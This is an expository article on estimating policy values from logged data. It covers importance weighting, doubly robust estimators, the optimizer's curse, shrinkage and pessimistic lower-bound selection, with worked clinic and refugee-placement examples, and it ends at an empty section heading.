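# The optimizer's curse and pessimism in choosing policies from logged data

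## Estimating a policy's value from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records collected under a different rule. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reasons for not testing the new rule directly: a trial may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Logged data are records of past decisions, each containing a situation, the action someone took and the outcome that followed. The policy that produced these records is called the behaviour policy, and it is often just the habits of many doctors or caseworkers. A policy's value is the average outcome it would produce in use. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a good policy from logged data alone, usually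 for a series of decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) traces its main difficulties to limited coverage in the data and to the mismatch between the data and the policy to be learned.

An invented example illustrates these terms. A clinic has treated 1,000 patients with either drug A or drug B. Of these patients, 600 had a mild form of an illness and 400 had a severe form. The doctors gave each drug to about half of the mild patients, but gave drug A to 90% of the severe patients.

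| Patients | Drug | Number treated | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Mild | B | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| Severe | A | 360 | 180 | 0.50 |
| Severe | B | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |

The behaviour policy has a value of about 0.658, since 658 patients recovered. A proposed new policy gives drug A to mild patients and drug B to severe ones. If the recovery rates in the table equal the true chances of recovery, which no real clinic could know, the new policy's value is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76. Support, or coverage, is how often the logged data contain the situations and actions that a policy would lead to. The new policy has little support for severe patients, because only 40 of them ever got drug B.

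### The missing outcome

For the 360 severe patients who took A, nobody knows what B would have done. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) uses medicine as one example of this gap, because a clinic observes only the outcome of the treatment a patient received. When a new policy would have chosen a different treatment for a patient, the data don't include the outcome of that choice.

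Testing a predictor is much easier than testing a policy, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) begins from this contrast. A programmer can test a classifier that detects cats on labelled photographs held out from training, and the same test set works for any classifier. With n held-out examples, the measured error rate of a fixed classifier lies within √(log(2/δ)/2n) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 photographs and 95 per cent confidence, that margin is 0.043 for any fixed classifier. No such guarantee carries over to policies, because a policy's choices determine which outcomes can be observed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes learning from logged data as answering "what if" questions, which are unavoidable because a policy can only do better than the recorded behaviour by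 doing something different.

The recovery rate among patients whose treatment happened to agree with the new policy overestimates the policy's value, because mild patients make up 88 per cent of this group but only 60 per cent of the clinic. Of the 340 patients in the group, 268 recovered, which gives an estimate of 0.79.

### Three estimators

Importance weighting, also called inverse probability weighting (IPW), repairs the shortcut. It counts each matching patient more heavily the less likely the doctors were to choose that treatment. Write μ(a|x) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation x, π(a|x) for the new policy's probability, and r for the outcome. The estimate from n records is

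$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}\, r_i .$$

A mild patient on A gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, a severe patient on B gets 1/0.1 = 10, and everyone else gets zero. The sum is 240 × 2 + 28 × 10 = 760, and the estimate is 0.76. The method is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, if the probabilities μ are correct and the doctors had some chance of taking each action the new policy would take.

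This estimate is noisy because each severe patient on B counts as ten. Two more recoveries among those 40 patients would have raised it by 0.02. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 0.056, whereas the standard error from a direct trial of the new policy on 1,000 patients would be 0.014.

Model-based evaluation, which many papers call the direct method, takes the opposite course and fills in the missing outcomes. An analyst fits a model r̂(x,a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, then averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

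$$\hat V_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a} \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

If the model makes a separate prediction for each row of the table, the estimate is again 0.76. Real records have too many kinds of patient for that, so analysts use simpler models. Suppose the model assumes that switching from A to B changes the chance of recovery by the same amount for everyone. Mild patients carry most of the weight in the comparison, and they do worse on B. A least-squares fit therefore predicts 0.77 for mild patients on A and only 0.48 for severe patients on B. The new policy's estimated value drops to 0.654, slightly below what the doctors already achieve.

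This calculation uses no large weights, so the estimate is stable, but it is unbiased only if the model's errors cancel over the actions that the new policy takes. More records of the same kind would not correct a wrong assumption. The error also differs from policy to policy. The same model estimates the value of "A for everyone" at 0.67, close to the true value of 0.68, and so ranks it above the better policy. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a paper on evaluating advertising systems, warns that a model can distort the ranking of candidates if it is inaccurate where a candidate policy acts and the old one did not.

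The doubly robust estimator, or augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), combines the two. Statisticians had long used the idea for incomplete data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to logged decisions of this one-step kind. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a|x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

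The oversimplified model gives a starting estimate of 0.654. Among the 300 mild patients on A, the model predicted 231 recoveries and 240 occurred, a gap of 9 that counts twice. Among the 40 severe patients on B, it predicted 19.2 and 28 occurred, a gap of 8.8 that counts ten times. The correction is (18 + 88)/1,000 = 0.106, which brings the estimate back to 0.76.

The name refers to having two chances of being right. Suppose the clinic's files wrongly list the doctors' probability of giving B to severe patients as 0.2 instead of 0.1, which halves the weight on those patients.

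| Estimator | Right probabilities, oversimplified model | Wrong probability, accurate model | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.760 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Model-based | 0.654 | 0.760 | 0.654 |
| Doubly robust | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.716 |

The last column follows from a result of Dudík and colleagues, who showed that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the probabilities, averaged over the new policy's actions. The bias is therefore zero if either error is zero, and usually smaller than either error if both are moderate.

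The combination also reduces noise, because the large weights multiply the model's errors instead of whole outcomes. In the clinic, the standard error falls from 0.056 to about 0.035 with the oversimplified model and to 0.032 with a perfect one. Some error remains even then because recovery is partly random, and the 40 severe patients on B are too few to average out that randomness. Dudík and colleagues saw the same pattern on nine public classification datasets, where the right answers are known. They hid the outcome of every action except one chosen at random, then compared each estimate with the truth over 500 repetitions. The model-based estimates had by far the largest bias. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors.

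None of the three can make up for an unsupported action, one that the logged data never or almost never contain in the situation at hand. If the doctors had given A to all 400 severe patients, the weighting formula would return 0.48, as though no severe patient would recover under the new policy. The oversimplified model would apply B's low recovery rate among mild patients to severe ones and return 0.64. Nothing in the records could reveal either error. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds the condition that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice and the outcome. If the doctors had reserved B for severe patients who looked sturdy and had not recorded this, the 70 per cent recovery rate would overstate how well B works, and all three estimates would include that error.

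### How errors grow over a sequence of decisions

Many policies govern a series of decisions. Suppose the clinic sees each patient monthly, the doctors choose between A and B by a coin toss each time, and a new policy specifies which drug to give at each visit. The importance weight of a patient's history is the product of the weights at each visit. It doubles every time the doctor's choice matches the policy's and becomes zero at the first mismatch. After ten visits, about one patient in 1,024 will have received the policy's choice every time, with a weight of 1,024. With 1,000 patients, the estimate depends on about one person. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes importance weighting as sub-sampling the patients whose treatment matched the new policy.

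Much milder differences between policies have the same effect in the end. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, work through a case with states arranged in a ring and two actions, a step left or a step right. The behaviour policy goes right with probability η and the new policy with probability 1 − η. After H steps the variance of the multiplied weight is A^H − 1, where

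$$A = \frac{\eta^3+(1-\eta)^3}{\eta(1-\eta)} .$$

When η = 0.4, the policies differ only in that one takes an action 40 per cent of the time and the other takes it 60 per cent of the time, and A is about 1.17. The variance is 3.7 after ten steps, about 2,200 after fifty and about five million after a hundred. The average weight should be 1, but at a hundred steps it would take about five million recorded sequences to reduce its standard error even to 1. If no single-step weight exceeds C, the error bound that Jiang and Xie derive grows with the square root of C^H/n. Over long sequences, the bound stays manageable only when C is very close to 1, which means the new policy is nearly the same as the old one.

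A common measure of how much precision is lost to uneven weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the clinic's single decision, it is 192 out of 1,000. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a test of offline reinforcement learning on a stroke registry, reports an effective sample size of about 94 out of 44,894 patients in one analysis, or 0.21 per cent, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10 per cent. The largest weight in that analysis was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

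Rescaling the weights by their average makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. The doubly robust estimator also helps, and Jiang and Li extended it to sequences by applying the one-step correction at each decision in turn. They also proved that when the whole history may affect what happens next, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below a sum that contains the squares of the multiplied weights. Even with a perfect model, a doubly robust estimator can only match this minimum.

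### The Q-function and the Bellman update

In the coin-tossing clinic, hardly anyone followed the new policy for ten visits, but about 500 patients took each drug every month. If a patient's present condition contains everything that matters for the future, an analyst can still estimate the policy's value by using data from all the months to learn what each drug does in each condition, then combining those results across visits. The patient's condition is called the state, and the assumption that the past matters only through the present state is called the Markov property.

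The chaining works through the Q-function. Q(s,a) is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It has to agree with itself from one step to the next: the Q-value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the average Q-value at the next state, for the action the policy would take there. The Bellman update turns this requirement into a calculation. It replaces the current guess for Q(s,a) by

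$$r + \gamma \times \big(\text{average } Q \text{ at the next state under the policy}\big),$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose drug A brings a severe patient no reward this month and an even chance of being mild or severe next month, and the current guesses for those two states under the policy are 0.8 and 0.7. With γ = 1, the updated Q-value of A is 0.75. When γ is below 1, each exact update shrinks the largest error in the guesses by at least that factor, so repetition leads to the true Q-function.

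With logged data, each update becomes a regression in which the analyst computes the target for every recorded step and fits a new Q-function to the targets. This can be much more accurate than importance weighting. For problems with a small, finite number of states and actions, Yin and colleagues show that squared error grows exponentially with the number of steps for importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator, but only quadratically for methods that pool records by state. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) find that evaluation is feasible only for policies close to the behaviour policy when the rules of the process can change from step to step, but is feasible for substantially different policies when the process is Markov and its rules stay fixed.

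Pooling still requires support in the logged data, now for the individual states and actions that the new policy would reach. As with a poorly chosen model in model-based evaluation, a poorly chosen family of Q-functions adds a bias that is hard to measure from the data. The update also uses Q-values for the new policy's actions at the next state, even if no one ever took those actions there.

### From one policy to many

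Everything so far concerns a policy fixed in advance. Yin and colleagues treat this task, policy evaluation, separately from policy learning, the search for the best policy that can be found from the data. Learning often uses the same update, but takes the maximum over all actions at the next state instead of the average over the policy's actions. The number of candidate policies is vast. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient distinguish 1,024 kinds of patient, so there are 2^1024 ways to assign one of two drugs to each kind.

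An estimate of a policy's value is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when the same records are used to search for the policy and to evaluate it. Jiang and Li require that the policy not depend on the data used to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) criticises published refugee-placement studies for using one model both to choose a policy and to score it. It adds that a second model fitted to fresh data may still share the first one's errors.

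Choosing among policies therefore raises two questions that evaluating a single policy does not. The first is how far the choice itself pushes the chosen policy's estimate above its true value, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The second is how much is lost through pessimism, the main remedy, which ranks policies by a cautious lower estimate. If the clinic subtracts two standard errors from each importance-weighted estimate, the new policy still ranks above the doctors' existing practice, 0.65 to 0.63. If it subtracts three, existing practice ranks higher, 0.61 to 0.59, and the clinic forgoes about ten recoveries in every hundred patients.

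## Proofs that the highest estimate is too high

An unbiased estimate is right on average for a policy fixed in advance, but the highest of several such estimates is usually too high, because a policy is more likely to rank first when chance has raised its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of how managers choose among projects whose value analysts have estimated. Others had already noticed it. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote about competitive bidding for risky ventures in 1971, K. C. Brown about an apparent bias in revenue estimates for investment projects in 1974, and Harrison and March about "postdecision surprise", the gap between what a choice brings and what the decision-maker expected, in 1984.

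The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in one line. Write V for an option's true value and V̂ for its estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then

$$\hat V_k - V_k \;\ge\; \hat V_k - V_b \;\ge\; \hat V_b - V_b .$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than k's. If b's estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero over repeated samples. The average of the left-hand side, the expected disappointment, is therefore zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that this average is zero only if the best option gets the highest estimate every time. The argument doesn't require normal or independent errors, and it works even if every estimate except b's is biased.

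### How large the overestimate is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets nothing. More options give chance more opportunities to produce a large error:

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
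|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The growth is slow because large normal errors are rare. For n equally good options, the figure never exceeds √(2 ln n).

The overestimate is smaller when the options' estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher estimate is too high by half that amount on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, choosing the higher one adds no bias. Two policies that treat most patients alike share many of their errors, because their estimates use mostly the same records.

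The estimated value of a policy that chooses an action separately for each kind of patient includes an overestimate from every kind. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes this version of the problem in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), having analysed it with Rogard and Lu in 2007 as a decision tree with two options in each of many strata. Suppose a clinic sees 1,024 equally common kinds of patient, both drugs cure exactly half of every kind, and 100 patients of each kind have taken each drug. An analyst assigns each kind the drug with the higher recorded recovery rate. The resulting policy has an estimated value of about 0.528 and a true value of 0.5.

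The overestimate of 0.028 is 18 times the standard error that the estimate would have for a policy fixed in advance (0.0016), so an ordinary confidence interval would almost never contain the true value. Averaging over many kinds of patient cancels random errors, but not errors that the analyst has selected for being positive. A Bellman update that takes a maximum over actions repeats this selection at every step.

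### False promises and bad choices

Gelman points out that the optimizer's curse makes the estimate too high but doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. When three options are worth the same, the decision-maker loses nothing by picking any of them, though the estimate for the chosen one is still too high.

Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values apart, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and found that disappointment falls as the best option becomes easier to identify. Their paper put it at 0.22 for a separation of 1.0. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a published correction, raised this to 0.54 and blamed an error in their simulation. The withdrawn figures match a different quantity, the average gap between the highest estimate and the value of the *best* option. Disappointment is the gap between the highest estimate and the value of the *chosen* option. Subtracting one from the other gives the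 regret, the value lost by choosing wrongly:

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Highest estimate minus best option's value | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) states this relation as an identity that holds in every sample and uses it to sort corrections by purpose. In the paper's simulations of experiments with two treatments, picking the highest uncorrected estimate was the best way to limit regret whenever the treatments really differed. The best method for an unbiased forecast was cross-fitting when the treatments were equal or moderately different, and no correction when the difference was large. Cross-fitting chooses a treatment on one part of the data,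 estimates its value on the rest, and then swaps the parts. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, which can leave a firm unable to tell whether the winner beats its existing practice.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected before seeing the data. Suppose the true values of the options are spread normally around m with standard deviation τ, and option i's estimate has standard error s_i. The adjusted estimate is

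$$\tilde V_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(\hat V_i - m).$$

This is the average true value of option i given its estimate. If the assumed spread is right, this average is the same whether the analyst picked the option in advance or because it ranked highest, so the expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate yields, on average, at least as much true value as choosing the one with the highest raw estimate.

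When every estimate has the same standard error and the same prior, the formula shrinks them all by the same fraction, so the forecast falls but the ranking doesn't change. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated drug tests in which the noise variance is four times the variance of the true effects, so the right adjustment keeps only a fifth of each measured effect. Senn compared drugs picked at random with drugs picked for the highest result out of ten. In both groups, the true effect rose by about 0.2 for each unit of measured effect.

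### When the noise is unequal

When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the highest can lead to a worse policy. Suppose an organisation's existing policy has a true value of 1.0, and plentiful records give its estimate a standard error of 0.05. Twenty new candidates are each worth 0.9, but their estimates have a standard error of 0.3 because the records contain few of the actions they would take. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the highest candidate estimate averages 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.87 = 1.46. More than 99.9 per cent of the time, at least one candidate's estimate is higher than the existing policy's, and the organisation switches to a policy worth 0.9. The average disappointment is 0.56, of which 0.10 is regret, the value lost by replacing the existing policy.

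More candidates of the same kind would increase the overestimate. With 1,000 of them, the winning estimate would average 1.87, but the organisation would still get 0.9.

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking here because it moves noisier estimates a larger fraction of the way to the prior mean. With a prior centred on 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a candidate's estimate keeps a tenth of its distance from 0.9, so 1.46 becomes 0.956. The existing policy's estimate keeps four fifths, so 1.0 becomes 0.98. After shrinkage, the existing policy ranks first in about 70 per cent of repeated samples.

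The Bayesian correction is only as good as its prior. If the analyst believes that policies typically differ by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best candidate's estimate shrinks only to 1.31, and that candidate still ranks first by a wide margin. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that recommends the correction, objected that adjusting the estimates merely produces new estimates. The objection is fair when the prior is a guess, but less so when past cases show how much options of this kind usually differ.

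Senn shows how much the winner's adjusted value can depend on the prior, even when the data are identical. In one of his examples, the highest measured effect is 3, the other treatments average 1, and the noise variance is half the prior variance. If the treatments' true effects are unrelated, the winner's adjusted value is 2. If 100 treatments belong to one family and have the same true effect, his formula gives about 1.01. If instead 90 per cent of the prior variation is between treatments within the family, it gives 2.25. A single set of 100 results provides some evidence of how similar related treatments are, but with only a few treatments, most of that information has to come from elsewhere.

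Analysts with many parallel cases often estimate the prior from the cases themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested a common version that assumes a normal prior. They ran simulations based on the economic mobility of American neighbourhoods, picking the most promising neighbourhoods in each of 50 areas. The method reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it, and its intervals contained the true value between 1 per cent and just over 80 per cent of the time, depending on the area. On average, they contained it less often where a normal curve fitted the spread of true values badly. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a separate shrinkage factor for each online experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the prior.

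### When fresh data repeat the error

Choosing an option using one set of records and estimating its value using another avoids the curse if the second estimate is unbiased for every option and independent of the first. The second estimate is then unbiased for the chosen option too, because it doesn't include the errors that influenced the choice. Model-based estimates often don't meet these conditions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin constructed two examples where a model fitted to fresh data has the same error as the first model.

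The first example concerns a model of the wrong shape. A treatment t can take any strength from 0 to 1, and the records contain all strengths equally often. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.9, then drops in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. There is no noise and the data are unlimited. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin by least squares, which has the slope

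$$\hat\beta=\frac{E[t\,f(t)]}{E[t^2]}=\frac{(1+0.9)/6}{1/3}=0.95,$$

where f is the true outcome curve. A rising line is highest at its right-hand end, so the analyst picks full strength and predicts an outcome of 0.95. The true outcome is 0, and a strength of 0.9 would have brought 1.

Splitting the data changes nothing, since with unlimited records each half gives the same line. The usual test of accuracy doesn't give much warning either. The line's mean squared error on the records is 0.0325, but the outcomes have a variance of only 0.083, so the line explains about 61 per cent of it. The example is more convincing with the peak at 0.99, because the line then explains 96 per cent of the variance but predicts 0.995 at full strength, where the true outcome is still 0.

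Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden collapse is unlikely with a single treatment scale. They argue that in real problems, with many recorded traits for each person, a simple model can be wrong in far more places without losing much accuracy overall. An optimiser selects the places where the prediction is highest, and in some of those the model's prediction will be too high.

In their second example the model has the right shape, and the trouble comes from regularisation, the practice of penalising large coefficients to keep a model stable. A resettlement agency sends refugees to place A (t = 0) or place B (t = 1), at random but almost always to B. Each person has one recorded trait x, which follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is bx plus noise in both places, for some b above zero, so placement makes no difference. The analyst fits

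$$\hat y = \beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3\,tx ,$$

which includes the truth as the case β₁ = 0, β₂ = b, β₃ = 0.

Since t is nearly always 1, x and tx are nearly the same throughout the records. The records therefore give clear evidence that β₂ + β₃ = b but little information about how b divides between the two coefficients. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty is proportional to b² if one coefficient takes all of b and to b²/2 if the two share it equally, so the fit comes out close to β₂ = β₃ = b/2.

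The fitted model correctly predicts bx at B but wrongly predicts bx/2 at A. For a person with x = −1, it predicts −b at B and −b/2 at A, although the true value is −b at both. The best policy according to the model sends everyone with a negative x to A and everyone else to B. Its predicted average outcome is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but its true average is zero, the same as for any other policy, and it leaves no one better or worse off.

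If 1 per cent of past refugees went to A, these wrong predictions would add only 0.0025b² to the model's mean squared error on the records. A second ridge regression, fitted to data on new refugees, would have the same near-duplicate columns, so it would divide b in the same way and estimate the same gain.

In the formal result, the share of people sent to A shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the sample size n grows, and the penalty shrinks more slowly. The model's error on the records then tends to zero and models fitted to separate samples agree, but the overestimate stays above roughly 0.13b. If a fixed share of people went to A and the penalty faded as records accumulated, the bias would eventually disappear, as the paper acknowledges for models of the right shape. The example therefore concerns actions that remain rare relative to the strength of the penalty. Bastani and colleagues also test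 model-based evaluation in a simulation of refugee placement and survey how often published studies rely on it.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Importance weighting on held-out records corrects all three sources of error: noise, a model of the wrong shape and regularisation. It does so because it uses the outcomes of people who actually received the actions in question. In the treatment example, take a policy that picks a strength at random between 0.99 and 1. The line predicts an average outcome of 0.945, but the 1% of records in this range average 0.05. In the refugee example, the few people with a negative x who were randomly assigned to A would show no gain on average.

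The method requires that the probabilities are known, that every action the new policy takes had some chance of appearing in the logged data, and that the policy was chosen without looking at the held-out records. The doubly robust estimator also works under these conditions. The main drawback of both methods is noise. For example, if 1 per cent of refugees went to A, each of those people counts a hundred times.

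Holding back records also makes the choice worse. Suppose the organisation with 20 candidates chooses on half its data. The candidates' standard errors rise from 0.3 to 0.42, the highest estimate averages 1.69, and the organisation still chooses a policy worse than its existing one almost every time. The other half of the data gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen policy, averaging 0.9, but with a standard error of 0.42 it still exceeds the existing policy's fresh estimate about four times in ten. Andrews and colleagues measured the loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, an American trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing the best site on half the data lowered the chosen site's average effect on participants' earnings by $514, or more than 26 per cent.

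Inference on winners avoids this loss by using all the data for both selection and estimation, then correcting for the selection. For their conditional method, Andrews and colleagues start from the fact that an option wins only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's. Given that it won, its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of this distribution. A simpler alternative, projection, widens the ordinary confidence interval enough to cover every option at once.

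For the 20 candidates, take a typical result in which the winner's estimate is 1.46 and the runner-up's is 1.32:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.46 | 0.87 to 2.05 |
| Conditional | 1.10 | −0.98 to 2.00 |
| Projection | 1.46 | 0.55 to 2.37 |

The conditional method removes most of the overestimate in this case, but its lower limit is so low that the interval is of little use. An option that wins narrowly could have a very low true value, because even a poor option would have an estimate just above the cut-off if it happened to win. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that applies the conditional correction within a wide projection interval. In their study of neighbourhoods, the average 95 per cent interval was 1.13 percentile points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid and 21.46 with the conditional method. *Flexible Inference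 for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) develops another conditional method, which adds randomness to the selection.

A correction can also show that the curse does not explain a disappointing replication. One JOBSTART site, in San Jose, had raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites found an effect of −$1,135. In simulations with plausible true effects, the estimate for the winning site was typically too high by nearly $2,000. But San Jose's estimate was so far above those of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed it by no more than $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the programme did work better in San Jose than at the later sites. Their conclusion relies on reconstructed standard errors, because the original data are no longer accessible,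 but they found that only an implausibly large error in the reconstruction would overturn it.

These methods assume that each estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value and that the analyst can estimate its standard error well. Researchers can apply them to policies scored on logged data, but *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) notes that the conditional calculation becomes demanding when there are many candidates or ties for first place. Neither inference on winners nor shrinkage, as described here, corrects a model that always errs in the same direction. With unlimited data, the straight line in the treatment example has no sampling error, so both methods would leave its forecast at 0.95.

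## Proofs for and against choosing by lower bound

Inference on winners corrects an estimate after the analyst has chosen a policy. Pessimism changes the choice itself. For each policy π, the analyst computes an estimate V̂(π) and a margin b(π), wide enough that every policy's true value V(π) probably lies within its margin of the estimate. The lower confidence bound is

$$L(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)-b(\pi),$$

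and the analyst picks the policy with the highest L. Algorithms that can collect new data often add the margin instead of subtracting it, because trying an uncertain action provides information for later decisions. An analyst who has only logged data gets no such benefit from a risky choice.

### Why regret depends on the best policy's margin

Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest lower bound. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, split the regret into three differences:

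$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\big]+\big[L(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[L(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The difference L(π*) − L(π̂) cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest lower bound. Nor can L(π̂) − V(π̂), because a valid lower bound never exceeds the true value. This leaves

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*)\;\le\;2\,b(\pi^*).$$

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the best policy. The factor of two is there because the best policy's estimate may already be too low by b(π*) before the analyst subtracts another b(π*). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore because they could not find where it first appeared.

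Plain maximisation, which picks the highest estimate, has a weaker guarantee. If π̂ now stands for the policy with the highest estimate, the same steps give

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is the disappointment, and it can be as large as the widest margin of any candidate, so a single candidate with few records can lead to a bad choice. The lower-bound rule subtracts each candidate's margin, so a candidate with a wide margin is chosen only if its estimated value is still the highest after the deduction. To find a good policy, the lower-bound rule therefore needs records of only that policy's actions, while plain maximisation also needs records of every other candidate's actions.

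Jiang and Xie call these two requirements single-policy coverage and all-policy coverage. All-policy coverage can be practically impossible to achieve. Suppose a process offers two choices at each of ten steps, and no two sequences of choices lead to the same state. There are 1,024 paths, and however the analyst collects the records, at least one path accounts for no more than 1/1,024 of them.

The proof works for any policy π, not only the best policy π*, so the chosen policy is at most 2b(π) worse than π. If the records contain almost no information about the best policy, the guarantee against that policy is useless, but the guarantee against the best of the well-recorded policies still holds.

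The lower bounds can also come from a set of models. Li and colleagues keep every model that fits the records acceptably and give each policy the lowest value that any of these models predicts. Jiang and Xie describe a similar method for sequences of decisions, which keeps every Q-function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the records. Both methods assume that the true model or Q-function is among those the analyst considers. In the treatment example, if the analyst considers only straight lines, neither method does better than shrinkage or inference on winners. Even with unlimited data, the lower bound at full strength would still be 0.95.

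### How wide the margin must be

The width matters a great deal for the organisation with one well-recorded policy (worth 1.0, standard error 0.05) and 20 noisy candidates (each worth 0.9, standard error 0.3). Over repeated samples, the results are:

| Margin, in standard errors | Chance of replacing the existing policy | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 0.100 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.091 |
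| 2 | 38% | 0.038 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.005 |
| 3.5 | 1.3% | 0.001 |

A margin of two standard errors would be cautious for one policy, but it often fails here because there are 20 candidates. The existing policy's lower bound averages 0.9 and each candidate's averages 0.3, so a candidate wins only if its value is overestimated by about 0.6, or two standard errors. Any one candidate has roughly a 2 per cent chance of that, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is much higher.

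The proof works only if all the bounds hold at once. A standard formula, which Xiao and colleagues use, sets the margin for k options at √(2 ln(k/δ)) standard errors, where δ is the accepted chance that any bound fails. For 21 policies and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.48 standard errors. This is somewhat wider than necessary if the errors are normal, because at 3.5 standard errors the chance that any of the 21 true values falls below its bound is about 0.5 per cent, compared with the accepted 5 per cent. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 4.45 standard errors for 1,001 policies.

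### Coverage and imitation

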